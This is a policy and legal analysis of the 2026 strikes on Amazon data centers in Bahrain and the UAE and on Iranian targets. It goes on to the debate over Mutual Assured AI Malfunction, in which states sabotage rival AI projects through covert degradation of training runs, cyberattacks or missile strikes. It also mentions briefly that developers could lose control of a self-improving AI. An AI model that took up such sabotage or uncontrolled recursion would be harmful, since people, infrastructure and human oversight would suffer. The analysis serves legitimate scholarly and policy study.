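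AWS's public status page did not confirm the July strike. CNN cited satellite images that showed extensive damage to the facility, though some of that damage could date from the spring. The attack does not seem to have interrupted any services, because Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere.

In September, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers had recovered by restoring backups or copying data to other regions, but data that was stored only in Bahrain and not moved in time was lost. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the company was working on replacing the damaged infrastructure and had promised an update in the coming months. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost. CNN reported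 that insurance for data centers has become much more expensive and that some insurers will no longer cover certain risks.

A few drones, which cost very little compared with a data center, disabled much of Amazon's capacity in two countries for at least half a year. They harmed Amazon's customers far less, because most could keep operating from elsewhere.

### What each side gave as its reason

Nobody had bombed an Iranian data center before Iran's first strikes, so they can't have been retaliation for a similar attack. Iran cited the sites' purpose. Fars said the attack on Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

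Bank Sepah's work for Iran's military is a likelier motive for the strike on the bank than retaliation for Iran's attacks on Amazon. The Jerusalem Post, citing Iran International, reported that the bank was processing military salaries when the missile hit, and Geopolitical Monitor places the strike in a campaign of sanctions and cyber operations against Iranian finance that had already lasted about a year. The United States and Israel might well have bombed the bank even if Iran had not attacked Amazon. The timing suggests retaliation, and both CNN and Moffet and Travers describe American or Israeli attacks on Iran's data centers as a response, but neither account quotes an official who said so.

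Iran's reply to that strike contains the clearest claim of license in the exchange. A spokesperson for the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, which commands Iran's military operations, called the attack on the bank "illegitimate" and said it freed Iran to target economic centers and banks linked to the United States and Israel, according to CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Iran threatens to strike Google, Microsoft, Nvidia sites in expanding infrastructure war* quotes a translation in which the spokesperson said the enemy had "left our hands open."

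That is an argument from justification. The United States and Israel had bombed a bank, so in Iran's view they could no longer object if Iran did the same. But the spokesperson was talking about banks, and Araghchi, too, described the loss as a bank branch and promised retribution for a crime. Tasnim published its list of technology sites the same day and described the war as expanding to infrastructure, so Iran may have regarded data centers as part of its answer, though its officials did not say they would attack data centers because they had lost one.

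The reasons stated in April and July had even less to do with Iranian data centers. RANE's *U.S. Attacks Iranian Bridge, Iran Hits Oracle Data Center in Dubai* (2026) noted that the IRGC presented its March 31 threat as retaliation for American and Israeli assassinations. The IRGC tied the April strikes to "the killing of Iranians" in a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Hours before the claimed hit on Oracle, American forces had partly destroyed a bridge near Tehran and reportedly killed eight people.

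Iran said it carried out the July attack because the United States had struck a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin the day before, and because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. In 2012, Iran had also retaliated against a different kind of target from the one it had lost, flooding the websites of American banks with traffic in response to sabotage of its nuclear program. Iran seems to choose American assets that it can reach and that are expensive to lose, whether or not they resemble what it has lost.

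The two host governments did little in their first statements to establish that data centers are off limits. Bahrain confirmed an Iranian attack without saying that it had hit a data center, and Dubai denied that an attack had taken place. In response to the strikes, the UAE has considered building data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In July, Iran asked for international condemnation of the attack on Darkhovin, which it described as a civilian facility still under construction, and said on the same day that it had destroyed a commercial data center.

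### When a data center is a lawful target

The two-part test for a military objective, effective contribution and definite advantage, comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The contribution can come from an object's nature, location, purpose or use, and the advantage must exist in the circumstances at the time. Bahrain and the UAE have joined the Protocol, but Iran, Israel and the United States have not. Just Security considers the definition universally accepted, and the targeting rules built on it bind all five states as customary law.

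Whether a data center contributes effectively to military action usually depends on what it does now and what its operator will use it for later. One that stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI does contribute. In Just Security's view, a contract between Amazon and an army isn't enough, because the particular site must serve the military or be almost certain to do so. The attacker must also establish this before striking and, on the prevailing view, treat the site as civilian if in doubt. If Iran bombed the Bahrain site to find out what it was for, as Fars suggested, it failed to establish the site's military use beforehand.

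The Gulf sites may have had military users. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence functions. Armies also prefer computing power close to the fighting, because transmission delays can make AI useless for urgent decisions. But the Pentagon normally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argued that Washington had made the Gulf's data centers dual-use for its military. But Just Security, UNIDIR, and Moffet and Travers found no public evidence that the sites Iran hit were serving any army in the war.

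Bank Sepah is a different case because its link to the armed forces is well known but fairly remote. Paying soldiers helps an army function, but so do many other civilian services. Just Security cites a standard that requires a "proximate nexus" between the object and the fighting, and a payroll system meets it much less clearly than software that selects targets.

### A site that serves banks and an army

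A single building could run payments for a country's banks on most of its servers and targeting software for its army on the rest. Just Security and UNIDIR both accept that such a building can be a military objective. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

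Lawyers disagree about what goes into that comparison. The United States and Israel hold that a building that can't be attacked in parts is a military objective as a whole, so the loss of the banks' servers doesn't count against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does count, and that the attacker must try to spare those servers if it can, for instance by using a cyber operation to shut the army out. Both views require the attacker to consider people outside the building. If a hospital's systems fail and patients die, the attacker must count the deaths it could have foreseen. Losing access to bank accounts for a week probably doesn't count unless customers suffer physically.

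The American reading therefore suits Iran better than the ICRC's does. If American forces were using the Amazon sites, Iran could cite Washington's position to argue that it did not have to weigh the harm to Gulf banks' servers.

Moffet and Travers are much more restrictive. They think a missile strike on a mixed data center risks being indiscriminate even if an army is using it, because a missile can't pick out the army's servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, which condemns an attack on mostly civilian servers when a more focused method could have been used. That reasoning works best against an attacker who had such a method. UNIDIR notes that the big cloud companies have advanced defenses against hackers, so a state like Iran might be able to hit a server with a drone but not hack it. The state would still have to show that the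 civilian harm was not excessive.

The three also treat backups differently. If the army can switch to copies elsewhere, destroying one building gains the attacker less. UNIDIR says backups must not affect the assessment of military advantage used in deciding whether the building is a military objective. Just Security agrees that the building remains a target, but thinks the smaller advantage matters for proportionality. Moffet and Travers don't discuss backups in these terms and focus on the civilian services that would fail. I find Just Security's approach the most natural, because a strike that barely inconveniences an army can't justify much civilian loss.

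Their conclusions about Iran follow from these differences. Moffet and Travers call its attacks on the data centers likely war crimes and say there is too little information to say the same of the strikes in Tehran. Just Security concludes that the Amazon strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one, but that the public record doesn't allow a definitive judgment. Just Security's more cautious conclusion seems right. The lack of public evidence of military use counts against Iran, but outsiders would be unlikely to know if a military was using a commercial cloud.

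A state must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers compare hosting military software in a civilian data center to putting a munitions factory in a residential area, and want states to keep military and civilian systems physically separate. Just Security points out that South Korea did this by building a separate defense data center, and that civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked it in 2017. Israel answers that commercial clouds offer computing power that state-owned centers can't match. Some writers want data centers to have special legal protection beyond these general rules.

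### Retaliation within a war

Even if the strike on Bank Sepah was illegal, it did not make civilian data centers lawful targets for Iran. The only doctrine that might have justified striking them is belligerent reprisal, in which a state at war breaks a rule of war to make its enemy stop breaking the rules. It differs from the armed reprisals that the UN Charter forbids because it concerns how a state fights, not whether it may use force.

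Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects. It does not bind Iran, Israel or the United States as a treaty rule, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law contains the same ban. The United States has objected to the ban since the 1980s, partly because it thinks the threat of reprisals helps deter violations. States that still claim the option of such reprisals accept strict conditions. The enemy must have broken the law first, other remedies must have failed, and the reprisal must follow a warning, be proportionate and end once the enemy complies.

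Iran's March 11 statement has some of these features, since it accused its enemies of an illegitimate act and warned people to stay a kilometer away from banks. But Iran never said it would stop if the United States and Israel left its banks alone. Its officials spoke of retribution, and within three weeks the IRGC was citing assassinations instead.

The location of the strikes further weakens the case for reprisal, because a reprisal may only be directed at the state that broke the rules, and neither Bahrain nor the UAE had bombed Bank Sepah. Iran could reply that Amazon is an American company, but many of the customers who lost services were in the Gulf.

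### What the same rules mean for sites in the United States

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which is worth $9 billion. In July, Iran argued that a company's data centers are lawful targets if the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence. If that were the law, all of Amazon's data centers would be lawful targets. Moffet and Travers count more than 900 of them in over 50 countries. The other three companies' sites would be in a similar position.

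Just Security's test is far narrower because it depends on what a particular building does, but it doesn't protect the United States itself. The Pentagon's storage rule is the best argument that the Gulf sites held no American military data, but it also means that this data is normally in the United States. If the United States were at war with a state that could reach data centers there, those that host military data or run military AI would be lawful targets, subject to proportionality and precautions, though the law of targeting doesn't permit anyone to start such a war.

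Israel's reported reason for bombing Sharif University was that a nominally civilian institution had ties to military research, though Israel released no detailed evidence. Iran's reason for attacking Amazon was very similar. Ramezani (2026) made the general point about universities in the title of his article, *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*. A government that accepts Israel's argument will struggle to explain why an American university or cloud company with much better documented defense work should be safe.

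UNIDIR warns that an attacker may feel compelled to strike data centers that hold an enemy's military data far from the fighting, which could draw neutral states into the conflict. The Israeli army reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025.

### Cloud sites and AI training clusters

None of these attacks was an attempt to stop a rival from building a dangerously powerful AI. Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it struck Amazon's data centers, and it didn't cite Amazon's future AI models as a threat. The strike on Sharif University comes closest to such an attempt, and the student who spoke to Hearst thought its purpose was to set back Iranian science. But the reported Israeli explanation concerned defense research, and the university, which trained Persian-language models under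 sanctions, was not close to building an AI that could dominate other countries.

The law would probably protect a training cluster better than a cloud site that runs military software. Just Security says a data center must be in current or planned military use to be a lawful target, so having once trained a model that an army now uses isn't enough. A cluster training a commercial model would therefore be hard to justify as a target unless the attacker could show that the armed forces were going to use the site. A government afraid of superintelligence would worry about what the model might do once it existed, which Article 52(2) doesn't obviously cover.

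A successful strike on a training cluster would also slow its owner down more than a strike on a cloud data center would. Amazon's customers mostly moved to other regions, but a company that loses its largest cluster during a training run may have nowhere else to continue it. That makes the first strike more attractive and gives the victim a stronger motive to retaliate.

Attacking data centers did not deter either side in this war. Iran's strikes on Amazon did not prevent the attacks on Bank Sepah and Sharif, and those attacks did not stop Iran from targeting Amazon again in July. By then the two sides were also bombing bridges, bases and nuclear sites, so sparing a data center would have done little to limit the war. Iran also had less to lose, because it has no cloud industry comparable to America's, and American companies had put expensive data centers within range of its drones. The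 United States and China would each risk far more in such an exchange.

Iran has since tried to use data centers as a deterrent. On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American AI data centers under construction in the Middle East if the United States resumed its strikes (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*). "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he told CNN (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). In July, Iran had asked the UN Security Council to condemn an attack on a civilian plant that was still being built. Rezaei was now threatening much the same kind of attack, which he expected to destroy mainly American wealth.

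## The proposal for mutual sabotage of AI projects

Iran threatened American AI data centers in November 2026 to deter more air strikes. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use a similar threat to deter a rival from building an AI that could dominate everyone else. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

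### Why a state might sabotage a rival's project

The proposal assumes that if one state alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that did science and engineering far better than people, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, describe the most likely route as an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up. The developer could also lose control of the AI, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

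Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that superintelligence would give one state so much power. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), they suggest that progress may come without a sudden jump, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that a state could probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate anyway. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, agreed that neither side would have much reason to sabotage the other if the gap between them stayed small. But if progress sped up, a lead of the same number of months could become a much larger gap in power.

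A government can act on this fear even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a decisive advantage would require a demanding set of technical conditions. A state that believed its survival was at stake might still accept some risk of nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining that advantage. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

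### The ladder and the exposed data centers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses. A worried state would begin with espionage and move up to covert sabotage that degrades a training run, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, also lists the energy infrastructure that training depends on as a possible physical target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

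"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends building large AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would kill fewer people and be easier to order, because the attacker would face less outrage and could more easily argue that the civilian harm was proportionate. Remote siting therefore makes the threat of a strike more believable, but it also makes carrying out the strike more tempting, and the same is true of any strike in return.

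Transparency is meant to keep states from threatening the wrong data centers. A data center used to answer customers' questions can look much like one used to train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, possibly AI-assisted, that could tell the two apart. Without inspections, each side would have to rely on its spies.

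The proposal's most unusual recommendation, made by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that states should not harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney went further and argued that states should work to keep their projects vulnerable as technology changes. For example, states might agree to keep their computing power centralized even if they could spread it out.

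MAIM is thus reciprocal from the start. If the United States can wreck a Chinese bid for superintelligence and China can wreck an American one, neither gains much by attempting one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that each side would slow its own development as well as its rival's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the arrangement "Threat of Sabotage" and says it may arise by default, but that its stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. An American government that adopted MAIM would therefore accept that a sufficiently dangerous American project is a fair target too.

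But the exposure of A's clusters can restrain A in two ways, and MAIM needs only the first. It should discourage A from racing, because B could destroy the clusters. It may also discourage A from sabotaging B, because B could destroy them in revenge. If that second fear is strong enough, B has little reason to believe A's threat of sabotage, and A's exposure no longer helps stop B from racing.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

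Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. Each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker afterward, and the threat has worked if nobody has to carry it out. Under MAIM, a country's AI project is enough to provoke a response, and its rival disrupts the project without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption." In the legal sense it is mostly prevention, since the attack the rival fears is still some way off, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses the term "preventive sabotage."

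Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, is visible in time to respond, and can be traced to the attacker. The victim's weapons survive the attack, and the counterstrike gets through. Nuclear weapons don't escape their owners' control, and everyone understands all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the common understanding, and that the other three features are uncertain.

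Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They have a point about attribution, since sabotage ruins a training run no matter who commits it, and the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who doesn't know where it will come from. But visibility matters at least as much under MAIM as in nuclear deterrence, because a state must find out about a project early enough to stop it and may get only one good chance to do so.

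Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the contrast with nuclear deterrence counts against the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes first strikes an established practice. He would rather ensure that attackers face consequences.

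In September 2025, before the second war with Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison shows that a state may carry out a threat of this kind, but the second war showed that it may have to do so more than once and that the victim may respond elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja write much more about the state that sabotages a project than about what the victim would do next.

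### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr published an early critique in 2025, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. One of their objections, as Mazarr restates it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block any attack, so its rival would have to strike early, when it knew least about how dangerous the project was.

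Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are easier than that. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Part of the disagreement is about what the attack has to achieve. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, but delaying a single project that depends on one enormous cluster might take very few. An attacker would need more if companies learned to spread training over many sites, which Wildeford and Delaney consider possible. A company could also rebuild or move to another site after an attack, and analysts disagree about how long the delay would last.

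Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that a believable threat would change a rival's behavior. A state that halts its project loses about as much as it would if it carried on and was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on, since the sabotage could fail. In *Refining MAIM*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis likewise argues that an attack would do too little harm to deter a determined rival. He describes deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive, and by that standard an attack has to leave the rival worse off than giving up would.

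The objection is strongest if the rival must give up advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the most severe threats to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so a state could comply and keep most of its AI industry. If it defied the threat, it might lose a cluster worth billions of dollars as well as the recursion. They also think the threat is useful even when it doesn't deter. A racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it hid its work and refused to negotiate, others would learn how hostile its intentions were. These effects would make a bid for dominance slower and more visible, but they wouldn't prevent it.

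Wildeford and Delaney raise the most important objection for the question of counterstrikes. They argue that a state can deter sabotage of its AI projects. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. The United States could strengthen that effect by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its projects and concealing their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on its rules.

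Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of nuclear warning, but as evidence that a vague threat can deter. They note that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and that no rival seems interested in finding out. The example supports their view of deterrence, but it also suggests that a vague American threat could deter China from sabotaging American AI, which weakens their case that states would actually climb the ladder.

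The United States had not settled on such a threat by mid-2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, called the lack of a clear posture on theft, sabotage and attacks on AI infrastructure a significant gap in American strategy. It recommended committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Sanctions are much milder than massive retaliation, and a government that feared for its survival would probably accept them.

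Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless activity. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall et al. also think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The threat would then become believable only late in the process, when there was least time to negotiate.

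### Where the line would be

A threat also needs a line that the other side can recognize. Wildeford and Delaney compare AI development to slicing a salami because each new model is only a little better than the last and none resembles a missile launch. If the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, it is unclear at what point China should act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one line is a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. They say this would clearly warrant disruption. Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would allow states to enforce earlier lines if it turned out to be faster. They also deny that a line has to be precise, though they concede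 that "AGI" would be too vague. Courts regularly apply words like "reasonable", and states can clarify a vague warning by talking to each other.

It has become harder to say when AI development becomes recursive. In 2025, the proposal could contrast fully autonomous research with the "AI-assisted" research of the day. A year later, Rendall and colleagues observed that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, and that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible. People may hand over research one task at a time, and a foreign intelligence service couldn't tell when people had stopped making the important decisions just by counting chips or measuring a site's power use.

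A rival may also misjudge who is behind a project. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. An American company could begin a recursion for commercial reasons, and Beijing could mistake it for a government bid for dominance.

With so much uncertainty, Rehman and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that poor information would push states toward early attacks anyway. The fear probably would exist without a doctrine, but a published doctrine could make it worse by officially confirming to each side that the other was preparing to strike. Inspections could make up for that if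 they began early. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept inspections mainly because of the threat of sabotage, so the threat would exist for some time before inspections began.

They also suggest that, if other communication fails, a government can use early acts of sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival that discovers an intruder in its main training cluster may not be able to tell whether the intrusion is a warning or the start of a larger attack.

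Mazarr questions whether there will be a line. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to reach factories and armies. No single moment would give one country the chance to dominate. In early 2026 he saw little sign that either government was thinking in terms of such a moment, and Chinese experts mostly seemed to regard the competition as gradual. If he is right, states have less to fear than MAIM assumes, and no obvious time to strike. He accepts that a government might still attack if it expected a sudden leap, whether or not one was coming.

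### If norms adapt

Rehman and his colleagues called a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive." Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that most people regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, these views would largely have to reverse.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the pursuit of total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense against it. As security experts grasp what artificial superintelligence (ASI) would mean, they write, "norms should shift toward greater vigilance about ASI's creation" and toward accepting its disruption. They expect that states would then have little trouble justifying sabotage to domestic and foreign audiences. Hendrycks and Khoja add that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

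Giving this answer means conceding much of what this report calls license as justification. If governments come to accept that a state may disrupt a project it considers a threat to its survival, they accept it for China as well as for the United States. If the United States relied on the new norm to sabotage a Chinese cluster, it could hardly call sabotage wrong in principle when China did the same. The UN panel of 2004 rejected preventive force for this reason.

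Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that, under the norm, a state loses its protection only by attempting a recursion, whether or not anyone has struck before. Suppose A sabotages B's recursion while training only modest models under inspection itself. B couldn't cite A's strike to justify destroying A's clusters, because A hasn't attempted a recursion. A first strike would then license further strikes only against projects that had also attempted one.

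This defense requires someone to judge who has crossed the line, and under MAIM the rival makes that judgment. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat. B is likely to see A very differently after A has destroyed B's best cluster. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the danger two states are in depends on the gap between their capabilities, not on the level either has reached. A's strike widens that gap in A's favor. Unless A also stops or slows its own work, B can use MAIM's reasoning to argue that A's project has become the destabilizing one.

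So far the concession concerns only justification, not law. Hendrycks and Khoja write that others could consider a bid for superintelligence an act of war, but a new political norm wouldn't by itself turn AI development into an armed attack. Even if governments made the norm law, they would create a general right to stop recursions, and B would gain no special right to strike back because it had been struck.

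### When a first strike provokes a second

Whether B strikes back depends on its fears and its means as well as its arguments. A simple threshold model can separate the effects of A's first strike. The model is only illustrative, because its units are arbitrary and nobody has measured these quantities for a real government.

Let H be the harm B expects if it does nothing, and p the chance that its own strike would prevent that harm. By striking, B expects to avert a loss of p × H. Let R be the harm B expects from retaliation, and C the diplomatic harm, such as sanctions and lost allies. B strikes if p × H is greater than R + C.

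A's first strike can change all four numbers. It may lower C, because A can no longer object convincingly and other governments are less inclined to punish B. It may raise H, because B now fears another strike as well as A's lead in AI. But it may also raise R by showing that A is willing to fight, or lower p by depriving B of some of the weapons, networks or spies it would need.

| | Before A's strike | After a strike that provokes | After a strike that deters |
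|---|---|---|---|
| Harm B expects if it does nothing (H) | 60 | 110 | 110 |
| Chance that B's strike prevents it (p) | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Loss B expects to avert (p × H) | 30 | 55 | 33 |
| Expected retaliation (R) | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Diplomatic cost (C) | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Total expected cost (R + C) | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Does B strike? | No | Yes | No |

Before A's strike, B expects to avert a loss of 30 at a cost of 60, so it holds back. In the middle column, greater fear raises the expected benefit to 55 and the lower diplomatic cost reduces the total cost to 45, so the benefit now exceeds the cost. Neither change would have been enough alone, since the lower diplomatic cost would leave a benefit of 30 against a cost of 45, and the greater fear would leave 55 against 60. An argument that A can't reject matters here because B was already close to striking for other reasons.

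In the last column, A's strike frightens B just as much and A loses just as much moral standing, but the strike also damages B's means and demonstrates A's resolve. B now expects that a strike of its own would avert a loss of 33 and bring a loss of 65. Either the damage or the show of resolve alone would have deterred B.

Some of the cases from earlier wars fit one column better than the other. Iraq in 1981 had little means of destroying Dimona and was already fighting Iran, so its p was low. Iran in March 2026 was already under heavy bombardment, so one more missile attack probably added little to the retaliation it could expect. R measures the additional retaliation that a strike brings, which suggests that a state its enemy is already bombing may expect very little.

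China and the United States would be hard to disarm with a single strike on a cluster, so p would probably change little. Their restraint would depend mostly on R, which includes the chance of nuclear war. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 10,000 on the same scale, a one percent chance that B's reply would lead to it adds 100 to R, and B holds back in every column. But A would have faced a similar risk when it struck first, and B might worry that A thought the risk was small or was too frightened to care.

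Covert sabotage changes the numbers less. If B blames a failed training run on faulty software, it has no new reason to strike. If B suspects A but can't prove it, H may rise while C stays high, because other governments haven't seen a first strike that would excuse one by B. This is one reason to start on the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder. A drawback of covert sabotage is that B may not learn what A objected to.

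The model leaves out anger, domestic politics and the choice of target. Iran responded to strikes on other kinds of targets by attacking banks and cloud data centers. A government may also retaliate because its public demands it, even if it doesn't expect retaliation to prevent anything. If Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings on nuclear programs carry over to AI, governments may also give H much more weight than R or C.

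### Fear and temptation in formal models

More formal analyses differ on what drives the danger. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) first models the race between the United States and China as a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what its rival does, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons," repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition less stable. In many such games, repetition instead helps the players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or an AI that neither controls.

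*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, starts from a different standoff. Each side gets 0 if both refrain. A side that strikes a restrained opponent gets −2, because the opponent retaliates. If the opponent strikes, a side gets −5 by holding back and −4 by striking too, since its own strike may weaken the opponent's forces. Each side therefore prefers peace if it expects peace, but does better by striking if it thinks the chance of an attack is greater than two in three.

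In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B would have sabotaged A anyway, so A's strike only gives B an excuse. In the other game, B attacks only out of fear, and A's strike could push its estimate past two in three. Reassurance could prevent the second strike in that game but would achieve little in Root's simplest version.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines how much the prospect of disaster restrains each side. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I a fixed cost of acting. The attacker breaks even when the prize is worth (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth 102 when π is one half and 910 when π is one tenth. Secure retaliatory forces, which lower π, make a first strike much less attractive, and so does a more destructive war, which raises D.

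In the paper's model of the AI race, the corresponding threshold for deploying a dangerous AI doesn't depend on D. A player that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival may deploy anyway, and there is no second strike to fear. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to supply the missing penalty, since only states that race would risk sabotage. But this requires states to reliably identify which others are racing, and the threat restrains racers only if sabotage would hurt them more than stopping would.

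### Making a strike seem less necessary

Some of MAIM's critics would rather reduce the fear that leads to a first strike. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States try to show that it would not threaten other nations' survival even if its AI made this easy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust such assurances. Patell and Guest reply that a rival doesn't need complete trust. It may already doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. A little more confidence that the United States wouldn't do so might be enough to keep the rival from going to war.

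Patell and Guest admit that convincing promises are hard to make. Consequences that would deter a country from breaking a promise today might not deter it once it had become overwhelmingly powerful, and new leaders might have different intentions. If a rival were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, probably nothing they propose would fully reassure that rival.

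Mazarr would combine resilience with pledges not to attack. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and to keep the ability to retaliate in many ways. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem to deter conflict. In the threshold model, such measures lower B's chance of success and raise the retaliation it can expect, so B is less likely to strike, whether first or second.

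This contradicts MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy hardening as a sign that a state is making a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a frightened rival would have only missiles left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Resilience therefore works best if the rival is also less afraid. That is much harder to achieve after A has bombed B's cluster, because B then has little reason to believe anything A says about restraint.

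## The 2026 proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centers

Supporters of MAIM intend their argument to apply to any state with a dangerous AI project. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published a report specifically about the United States and China for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Part of it concerns what Washington should do if China is about to reach AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, before the United States does. The report attracted attention in China because its options included military strikes on Chinese data centers.

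### What Stokes advised

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, but he does not predict that it will arrive or that China will build it first. He divides the competition into four phases: first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then one has it and the other doesn't, and finally both have it. He adds that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't emerge at a single, observable moment.

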